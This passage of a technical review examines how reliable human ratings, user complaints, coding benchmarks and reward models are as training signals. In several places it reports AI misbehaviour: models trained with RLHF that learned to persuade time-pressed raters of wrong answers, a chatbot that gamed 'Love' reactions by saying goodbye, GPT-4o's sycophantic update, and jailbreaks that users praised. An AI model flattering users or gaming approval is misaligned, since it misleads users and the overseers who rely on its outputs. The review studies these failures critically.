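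The workers pointed out only 9 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One worker had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star and mentioned the planet Venus. The response swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu concludes that raters construct preferences during the task, but the experiment more firmly supports a narrower point, that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they did not make. Some workers may have noticed the swap and trusted the website, or decided it was not worth reporting. About 40 per cent showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. The swap also came after the choice, so the original labels were intact. The result is a good reason not to treat a rater's later explanation as a record of what caused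 the label, but it is not evidence that 91 per cent of labels are arbitrary.

Language models acting as judges have a related weakness. Wu told 13 models that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model reversed its choice 91.4 per cent of the time. It had received no new facts, so these reversals are not evidence that its first labels were mistaken.

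### Errors that raters do not notice

A rater can also read carefully, hold a firm preference and still miss a fault in the response. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed this early on with the chat models of the time, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers scored responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

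The researchers then instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but the correlation alone does not show that a confident tone raises the score, because better answers may also sound more confident.

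Raters can make mistakes even when they are paying attention. When one of two responses in the study belonged to a different prompt, workers scored it lower more than 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also rated these misplaced responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. Their poor overall impression of a response seems to have lowered their rating of its factual accuracy.

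A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on approval makes such errors harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, programming students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

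| Task and reward used in training | Raters' error rate before RLHF | Raters' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved the models' work more often after RLHF, but its correctness barely improved. With the general reward model, people accepted 70.2 per cent of wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent.

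In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the part RLHF played in this. They inspected the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

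Their criticism is about how the models came to write persuasive wrong answers. It doesn't change the fact that human raters under time pressure accepted most of those answers.

More recent work suggests that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's output on teaching videos and asked education experts to check it. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. Catching an error rarely led them to change their own ratings. They revised 21 per cent of ratings where the AI judge was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. An expert whose rating was already correct had no reason to change it, so a team that looked only at revised ratings could miss many of the errors that experts caught.

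### Trained, untrained and expert raters

If mistakes explained most disagreement, training should bring raters close together. In an appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report a small comparison in which highly educated staff with several rounds of training and raters hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of responses. They could prefer either response or call the two equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 per cent (about nine pairs).

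On the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie. Yan and colleagues also report that, without ties, the two groups' ratings were consistent in 77 per cent of cases and opposite in 6.5 per cent. These figures do not add up to 100, so they presumably leave out the ties of only one group. If so, the groups chose the same response in roughly 92 per cent of the cases where both picked a winner. Training seems to have affected whether raters saw a difference much more than which response they preferred.

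The comparison has no reference answers, so it cannot show which group was right. GPT-4 agreed with the trained group on 64 per cent of a further sample and with the public on 44 per cent. The researchers chose that sample to focus on cases where the two groups differed, so the 64 per cent cannot be compared with the 70 per cent from the full set.

Experts with the same training and instructions can still disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a common guide to score 360 responses about mental health on eight criteria. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means identical scores and values near 0 mean the scores have almost nothing in common. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach to clinical care, and the differences between these approaches led to different scores. The paper concludes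 that the psychiatrists truly disagreed, rather than that the scores differed because of measurement error. The interviews make this plausible, but Wu's experiment shows that people can also produce coherent reasons after the fact, so repeated ratings would have been a stronger check.

How well experts agree also depends on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user and 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the user said.

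### What averaging can and cannot remove

A majority vote works well against independent mistakes. Suppose each rater picks the worse response 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two raters are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Three raters therefore cut the error rate from 20 to about 10 per cent, and more raters would cut it further.

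Now suppose that each rater is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but for two reasons. One pair in ten misleads every rater, for example with a confident false claim. On the other pairs, each rater independently makes a mistake with probability 1/9. A single rater's error rate is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, but the majority is wrong more often than before.

| Number of raters | Majority wrong, independent slips only | Majority wrong, with shared traps |
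|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Very many | Near 0% | 10% |

Shared mistakes also make raters look more reliable. Two raters agree on 68 per cent of pairs when their mistakes are independent, and on 82 per cent when some are shared. A team that judged its labels by agreement would therefore prefer the raters who share mistakes, although their majority vote is wrong more often.

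A majority vote is less reliable than a single rater when most raters are likely to be fooled. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers from one of the trained models. If three such people voted independently, the majority would accept 78 per cent of them.

Averaging can still greatly reduce the effect of differences between individual raters. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. On four of the five scales, the reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26, but the estimated reliability of the panel average was 0.79 to 0.84. On the fifth scale, which measured a skill that the simulated clients gave the counsellor little chance to show, reliability rose only from 0.03 to 0.30. Even when reliability is high, the whole panel may share a mistake.

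Non-attitudes cause a different problem, because the votes have no right answer to converge on. If three raters choose at random between two responses, all three agree a quarter of the time, and a majority vote always produces a winner. Such choices aren't always random, either. Wu describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason. With a bias like that, collecting more labels would only make a meaningless preference look more certain.

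## When users complain, is the response at fault?

Hired raters usually judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote, so they have to guess what the writer wanted. Users who complain about a response to their own prompt know what they wanted, but they may have left something out of the prompt or be wrong about the facts.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied complaints in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people mainly test models, and WildChat comes from a free service where people brought everyday tasks in exchange for sharing their logs. The researchers looked for feedback in the user's next message, not in a rating. They used four classes of negative feedback from earlier work:

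- repeating or rephrasing the request
- pointing out that the response is wrong, without a correction
- pointing out that it is wrong and correcting it
- asking for something that the response left out or left unclear

These classes describe what a complaint contains, not what caused it. "No, it should be 4" counts as a complaint with a correction whether the model answered 8, which is a response failure, or 8/3, which is the population variance.

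Complaints also miss users who are dissatisfied but don't say so. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared users' messages with the users' own reports of dissatisfaction, which made up 17.8 per cent of the labels. On a measure where guessing would score 17.8, models that read the messages scored at most about 15 points higher. Much of the dissatisfaction therefore leaves little trace in the text. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that the feedback users do give often lacks the detail needed to act on it.

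### Vague prompts, toxic prompts and refusals

Liu and colleagues tested three other explanations for complaints: poor prompts, toxic prompts and refusals. They measured prompt quality on a scale with seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and creativity, and compared prompts that led to complaints or praise with randomly chosen ones.

| Prompts | LMSYS, average quality | LMSYS, specificity | WildChat, average quality | WildChat, specificity |
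|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.314 | 0.242 |
| Followed by a complaint | 0.231 | 0.222 | 0.317 | 0.240 |
| Followed by praise | 0.181 | 0.124 | 0.331 | 0.168 |

In LMSYS, prompts that led to complaints were of lower quality than random ones, but in WildChat they were no worse. Vague prompts may therefore explain some complaints in LMSYS, where people testing models often bring odd or ill-defined tasks. But the quality score is only a rough guide to underspecification, because it also includes complexity and creativity. "Compute the sample variance of 2, 4, 6" leaves nothing out but would score poorly on both. The LMSYS complaint prompts scored lower on all seven criteria, so missing detail was not the only difference.

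The toxicity of prompts did little to explain complaints. Prompts that led to complaints were slightly more toxic than random ones in LMSYS and about as toxic in WildChat. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of responses in every group and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that most negative feedback results from an unsatisfying answer. That is plausible, but their tests don't rule out a missing fact in a prompt that looks complete, a difference in taste or a mistake by the user.

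The complaint samples are also unreliable because GPT-4o-mini selected them. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, only 30 per cent of the messages it marked as negative feedback contained any. On an easier set of short excerpts, the figure was 69 per cent. The samples probably include many ordinary messages, which would make complaints look more like random messages than they are.

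### Giving the same prompt to a stronger model

A more direct test is to keep the prompt and change the model. If a stronger model gives a much better answer to the same prompt, the prompt did not prevent a good answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer the original prompts without seeing the first response or the complaint. A reward model then scored the old and new responses. The old ones came mostly from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, in LMSYS and from 2023 versions of GPT in WildChat.

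On LMSYS, the new response beat the old one in 86 per cent of complaint cases and 88 per cent of random cases. On WildChat, the figures were 90 and 88 per cent. With 1,000 conversations in each sample, differences of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

Judging by the reward model's scores, the responses could usually be improved without changing the prompt. This does not show that 86 per cent of complaints were the response's fault, because the older models were weaker throughout, and the new model won just as often in the random sample. Misidentified complaints could also hide a difference between real complaints and the random sample. If only 30 per cent of the LMSYS complaint sample were real complaints and the rest behaved like the random sample, a win rate of 81 per cent on the real ones would produce the observed 86 per cent overall.

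The reward model is another weakness because its input includes the prompt and the response but not what the user had in mind. Suppose a user wants the sample variance of 2, 4, 6 but doesn't say so, and both models answer 8/3, the population variance. If the stronger model explains its answer better, it wins the comparison, and the user complains again.

Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by rescoring the responses with the complaint added to the reward model's input. They also tested responses written with access to the complaint.

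| Response tested | Compared with | LMSYS, scored without / with complaint | WildChat, scored without / with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, prompt only | Original response | 86% / 81% | 90% / 89% |
| Original model's next reply, after the complaint | Original response | 25% / 58% | 29% / 74% |
| Stronger model, given the complaint | Original response | 61% / 89% | 46% / 84% |
| Stronger model, given the complaint | Stronger model, prompt only | 19% / 48% | 9% / 44% |

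When the reward model took the complaint into account, using a stronger model helped more than showing the original model the complaint. The stronger model, given only the prompt, won 81 and 89 per cent of comparisons, while the original model won 58 and 74 per cent against its own first attempt after reading the complaint. This suggests that the model's ability was often the main limit. But a complaint such as "that's wrong" supplies little information, and a weak model may fail to use a good correction.

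The second row also shows how much the result depends on the scoring. When the complaint was left out, the reward model usually preferred the response that the user had criticised. This is partly expected, because a reply to a complaint may make little sense as an answer to the original prompt.

In the last row, the complaint gave the stronger model no advantage, even when the reward model had access to it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such results to poor scoring. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts, then had a language model revise each answer with and without a simulated complaint. In 205 cases, only the revision written with the complaint fixed the error, but a strong LLM judge preferred that revision just 55 per cent of the time. When the planted error was the only difference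 between two responses, a judge picked the correct one at least 96 per cent of the time, so the other changes made during revision seem to have interfered with the judging.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised responses that had drawn real complaints, and automatically checked whether each revision addressed the complaint. This is closer to a test of what caused the complaint than asking which response is better overall. Their larger model's revisions addressed 70 per cent of the complaints when the prompt left the complaint out and 89 per cent when it was included. On these real cases, however, the automatic check agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24).

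The researchers had first removed complaints that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. Only 47.9 per cent of complaints remained. Multiplying this by the 70 per cent gives a rough estimate that a third of all complaints concern a general fault that a strong model can find and fix unaided. These are the clearest response failures. The true share of complaints about general faults may be higher, because some faults are too hard for the model to fix. Underspecified prompts do not explain all the removed complaints, since a message such as "Are you sure?" may contain nothing to act on.

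### Training on complaints

If complaints reveal a model's weaknesses, training on better answers to the prompts that drew complaints should help more than training on better answers to random prompts. Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on new responses from GPT-4o-mini. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers.

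| Model and source of training prompts | MT-Bench: random prompts / complaint prompts / complaint prompts, answers written with the complaint | WildBench: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 / 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.9 / 28.7 / 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 / 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.7 / 28.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 / 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 49.0 / 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 / 5.77 / 6.32 | 56.2 / 51.7 / 31.8 |

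Choosing prompts that had drawn complaints improved Vicuna's score on MT-Bench but not Mistral's, and it improved neither model's score on WildBench. Answers written with the complaint in mind gave the best MT-Bench score in three of four cases and the worst WildBench score in all four.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are clearer, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. This is likely because the model learned to produce the corrected answer from the original prompt, without the complaint that explained the correction. If the pasta recipe were in the data, the model would learn to answer a plain request for pasta with a vegan dish.

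They also tried KTO, which makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, and ignores what the user wrote. It improved Mistral's scores but left Vicuna almost unchanged on MT-Bench and made it worse on WildBench.

### When praise misleads

Praise is no more reliable than complaints as a guide to quality. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues inspected these prompts and found that users often praised a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the praised LMSYS prompts were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A developer who trained on this praise would reward the model for complying with such requests.

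Sincere praise can also mislead. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the model had endorsed. They thanked it with phrases such as "you've opened my eyes", and most expressed no regret. Such cases were very rare, but a filter for complaints would miss them.

Praise may also depend on when users give it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Users often gave these at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version received 28 per cent more of these reactions, but its score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 16 per cent. It also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of messages, up from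 0.7, sometimes when the user did not want to leave.

The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

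OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the newly added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, which may also have contributed, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

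OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user results. The user trial was not an independent check on the ratings used in training, because both depended on whether users liked the answers, and sycophancy raises both scores if people enjoy being agreed with.

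### Tracing failures in coding tests

A failed coding test is easier to investigate than a complaint, because the task description, the tests and a reference solution are on record. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that developers reported and fixed in open-source software. A model reads the description and changes the code, and hidden tests take the place of the rater by checking whether the change works.

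OpenAI has audited these tasks several times. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. They flagged 38.3 per cent for underspecified descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI deliberately erred towards flagging, so a serious objection from any one of three reviewers was enough. It kept 500 tasks that had passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

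Many faults remained even after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
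| Tests check for unstated features | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |
| No material fault found | 40.6% | |

The model is the most likely cause only for the last group, about 56 tasks. The audit looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so the shares do not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

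When a model is good, even a modest share of faulty tasks can account for most of its failures. If 16 per cent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, a model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 58 per cent of the benchmark, and the faulty tasks account for 28 per cent of its failures. A model that solves 90 per cent of the sound tasks fails about 24 per cent, and the faulty tasks account for 66 per cent of its failures. Similarly, as responses improve, unclear prompts and mistaken users may account for a larger share of the remaining low ratings, unless they become rarer too.

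OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. The two reviews sometimes disagreed on the type of fault, even though the reviewers had the description, the tests and the reference solution.

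A fault can be hard to attribute when it is a mismatch between a task's description and its tests. OpenAI changed its label for one category from "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts". In the example with three bugs, a developer could make the task fair by either removing the tests for the two unmentioned bugs or adding those bugs to the description. Other faults are clearly in the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, describes tests that require an "is not one of" check to return false for a value that is not on the list. A correct solution fails these tests, much as a good response gets a low rating from a rater who has the facts backwards.

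Passing a test can also be misleading. The best models now pass 80.3 per cent of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 per cent must be both broken and passed. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. A model's training data may also have included the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

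## When a reward model contradicts a label, which is wrong?

Developers usually test a reward model on labels that they kept out of its training, and report how often the model and the rater prefer the same response. As with a failed coding test, either side may be at fault when they differ. Suppose that each pair has one better response, that the reward model picks it with probability a, and that labels flip at rate ε regardless of content. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

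agreement = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

With a = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A reward model that is right nine times out of ten therefore scores only 74 per cent, and a perfect one would score 80. Solving for a gives the true accuracy:

a = (agreement − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The flip rate has to be estimated from other data, because many combinations of a and ε give the same agreement score. When the model agrees with 74 per cent of the labels, the flip rate determines how many of the other 26 per cent are wrong.

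| Flip rate ε | True accuracy a | Contradictions in which the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% |
| 26% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is aε divided by 0.26. It passes 50 per cent once the model makes fewer errors than the raters do.

Agreement between raters is a poor guide to the flip rate, because it also depends on taste, unclear prompts and shared mistakes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and about 73 per cent among OpenAI's raters. If independent flips caused all the disagreement, the flip rates would be about 25 and 16 per cent.

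The formula also fails when flips depend on content. If a is still 0.9 and ε is still 0.2, but the model makes all its errors on pairs with flipped labels, agreement is 90 per cent and the inverted formula gives an impossible accuracy of 117 per cent. This might happen when a confident false claim misleads both the model and the raters. If none of the model's errors fall on those pairs, agreement is 70 per cent and the formula gives 83 per cent. Some overlap is likely, because reward models learn from raters' labels and can reproduce their mistakes.

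When no single answer is right, a reward model has no true accuracy. If 70 per cent of raters prefer a bare number and 30 per cent prefer a derivation, a model that always predicts the majority's choice matches 70 per cent of labels. Treating that model as perfect implies that 30 per cent of labels are flipped, which counts every minority preference as a mistake.

### Reward models on disputed pairs

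Ideally, a reward model would give its preferred response a smaller lead when raters disagree than when they agree. Zhang and colleagues, who had attributed most disputes to style and unclear prompts, tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

One of their models learned to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores. It scored its preferred response an average of 1.57 points higher than the other on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points higher on pairs that most raters considered tied. The average gap was 1.22 points on disputed pairs and 1.34 on the subset where raters on both sides had a significant preference, so the gap on the sharpest disputes was closer to the gap on agreed pairs than to the gap on ties.

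Training on every rater's label instead of the majority vote made a Bradley–Terry model less decisive on MultiPref in general, but the model still could not distinguish disputes from agreement. The average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more suspect than a random undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of dispute, most standard models reached 0.44 to 0.49, and Nemotron, a large ready-made model, reached only 0.40. A small gap, like an even split of the labels, can reflect either indifference or firm disagreement between raters.

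LLM judges were no better at recognising when raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref, and it named a winner in 73.8 per cent of pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1 per cent of pairs where they agreed.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

To represent disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that predicts a range of rewards for each response. It describes the reward of response A by a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ_A and variance σ_A². The difference between two rewards then also follows a normal distribution:

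r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ allows for raters who judge similar responses similarly. During training, the researchers set it higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to its share among the raters.

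Suppose two responses, A and B, have the same mean reward and ρ is 0. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92 per cent of raters will call the pair a tie. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts that only 19 per cent will call it a tie, while 24 per cent will significantly prefer A and another 24 per cent B. A standard reward model would score the two responses equally in both cases.

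The researchers looked for disputes by calculating |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where λ is a weight tuned on separate data, and treated low values as likely disputes. This gave an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, without making the model less accurate at predicting preferences. An earlier mean–variance method by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, reached 0.549 and 0.573 and predicted preferences much less accurately.

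A classifier was best at identifying disputed pairs in HelpSteer2, with an AUROC of 0.648. It predicts what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5, then finds divisive responses by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The improvement over standard models is clear but modest, since the classifier still ranks a disputed pair below an undisputed one about 35 per cent of the time.

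Predicted variance does not show what caused a dispute, because different causes can spread the labels equally widely. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank WildBench prompts by how divisive their responses were, then read the top 50. They found 21 prompts on which people might disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 that were underspecified. At least 21 fell into neither group. Because only 8 were underspecified, a team that tried to fix all 50 by adding missing details would have misdiagnosed most of them.

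### Rechecking contradicted labels

Wang and colleagues searched for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders and averaged the leads that the models gave to the chosen response:

average lead = (1/10) Σ (r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected))

The average lead was negative for about 25 per cent of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. The researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with the most negative leads, 54.4 per cent of those with leads near zero and 95.6 per cent of the 500 with the largest positive leads.

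GPT-4's judgements suggest that about five in six of the strongest contradictions were label errors, and that pairs with leads near zero were mostly unclear. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind the user wants. But the ten models shared their training data, and GPT-4 may share some of their biases, so the agreement between them is not independent proof.

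In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the same dataset with eight reward models trained on other data. On 7.1 per cent of pairs, none of the models agreed with the label, and on another 18.7 per cent, only one to three did. In one pair where all eight contradicted the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys.

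Three members of the researchers' laboratory then relabelled 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the reward models. They could also mark both responses as good or both as bad. The researchers examined three groups of problem labels to look for causes.

| Apparent cause | No model agreed, and most relabellers rejected the label | Most relabellers called both responses bad | Relabellers disagreed with one another |
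|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64 per cent is a share of only those labels that all eight models contradicted and the relabellers did not uphold. The percentages in that column match counts of 21, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which total 33 pairs. If those are the true counts, 21 of the 40 sampled pairs were clear mistakes, and such mistakes make up roughly 4 per cent of the whole dataset. These figures may still be too high, because the researchers also counted a pair as a mistake when the relabellers left no explanation, reasoning that the error was usually obvious.

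A more recent audit found a lower share of errors among suspect labels. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that conflict with those of similar prompts. They measured the probability a language model assigned to the rater's choice, first with no examples and then with each of 15 similar labelled pairs, one at a time. A sharp drop in probability suggests that the label follows a different standard from its neighbours. They also flagged labels at the other extreme, to which the model had assigned a very low probability without examples.

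This method flagged about 8,500 labels in HH-RLHF's training data. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It confirmed a contradiction in 41 per cent of cases and judged the flagged label wrong in 32.4 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for randomly chosen labels. A related search of HelpSteer2 found 70 pairs of similar responses with very different scores, and Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18.

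The number of errors found also depends on the checker. In HH-RLHF's test data, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When Song and colleagues added two other language models, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The three gave the same verdict on 48 per cent of the pairs.

That uncertainty also affects the accuracy formula. Gemini flagged 18.4 per cent of randomly chosen test labels as wrong. If that is the flip rate, a model that agrees with 68.5 per cent of the test labels has a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. If only a fifth of the flagged labels were actually wrong, in line with the 38 unanimous verdicts out of 191, its true accuracy would be about 70 per cent.

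Song and colleagues also report that a model trained with DPO fails to learn the labels that Gemini rejected. By the end of training, it preferred the chosen response in only 41 per cent of these pairs, compared with 71 per cent of clean ones. They take this as evidence that the labels are wrong, but raters with a consistent minority taste would produce the same result, because the majority's labels on similar prompts would train the model to prefer the other response.

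### When the reward model is at fault

The most direct way to find a reward model's errors is to test it on pairs whose better response is known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 items built for this purpose. In most items, the model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Domain | Items | How the researchers established the right answer | Best score at publication |
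|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 87.2% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Code checked the instruction, and people checked each item | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of each item | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a manual check of each item | 96.9% |
| Staying on topic | 495 | Altered prompts produced the bad responses; people checked only the method | 98.4% |
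| Ties | 102 | Researchers wrote and checked the questions | 90.6% |

When a reward model contradicts a label for precise instructions, the reward model is almost certainly wrong, and even the best one failed on about a third of these items. The factuality labels are less reliable. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the factuality items because the two language models disagreed, but both models could share a false belief about an item that was kept. The researchers also left underspecified and subjective requests out of the safety items, so those scores are little evidence of how reward models handle unclear prompts.

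The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If an ordinary benchmark labeled one right answer as better than another and the reward model scored them the other way around, the disagreement would count as an error in the label or the model, although neither is wrong.

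Some reward model errors follow a pattern. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses, for example by making them longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon, and compared reward models' preferences with people's. Its measure of the mismatch exceeded 50 per cent for vagueness and jargon, was also substantial for length and flattery, and was about 15 per cent for structure, such as lists. LLM judges had similar biases, most of all towards length and vagueness, so they may agree with a reward model when it is wrong.

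A reward model's preference for certain lengths does not have to come from the raters. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. When half were swapped, the labels contained no information about which response was better, but the resulting scores still ordered responses by length. Malik and colleagues found that reward models also have a slight bias, unrelated to quality, towards text from the language model they are based on.

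Style can account for a large share of a model's errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong responses. One earlier model with 70 billion parameters was right on 92.1 per cent of the easy pairs but only 54.0 per cent of the hard ones, where the style favours the worse response. If such a model contradicts a label favouring a short, plain answer, the label may well be correct. The best new model scored 97.6 per cent on the easy pairs and 93.5 per cent on the hard ones, so reward models need not have this problem.

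### Removing, flipping or rechecking labels

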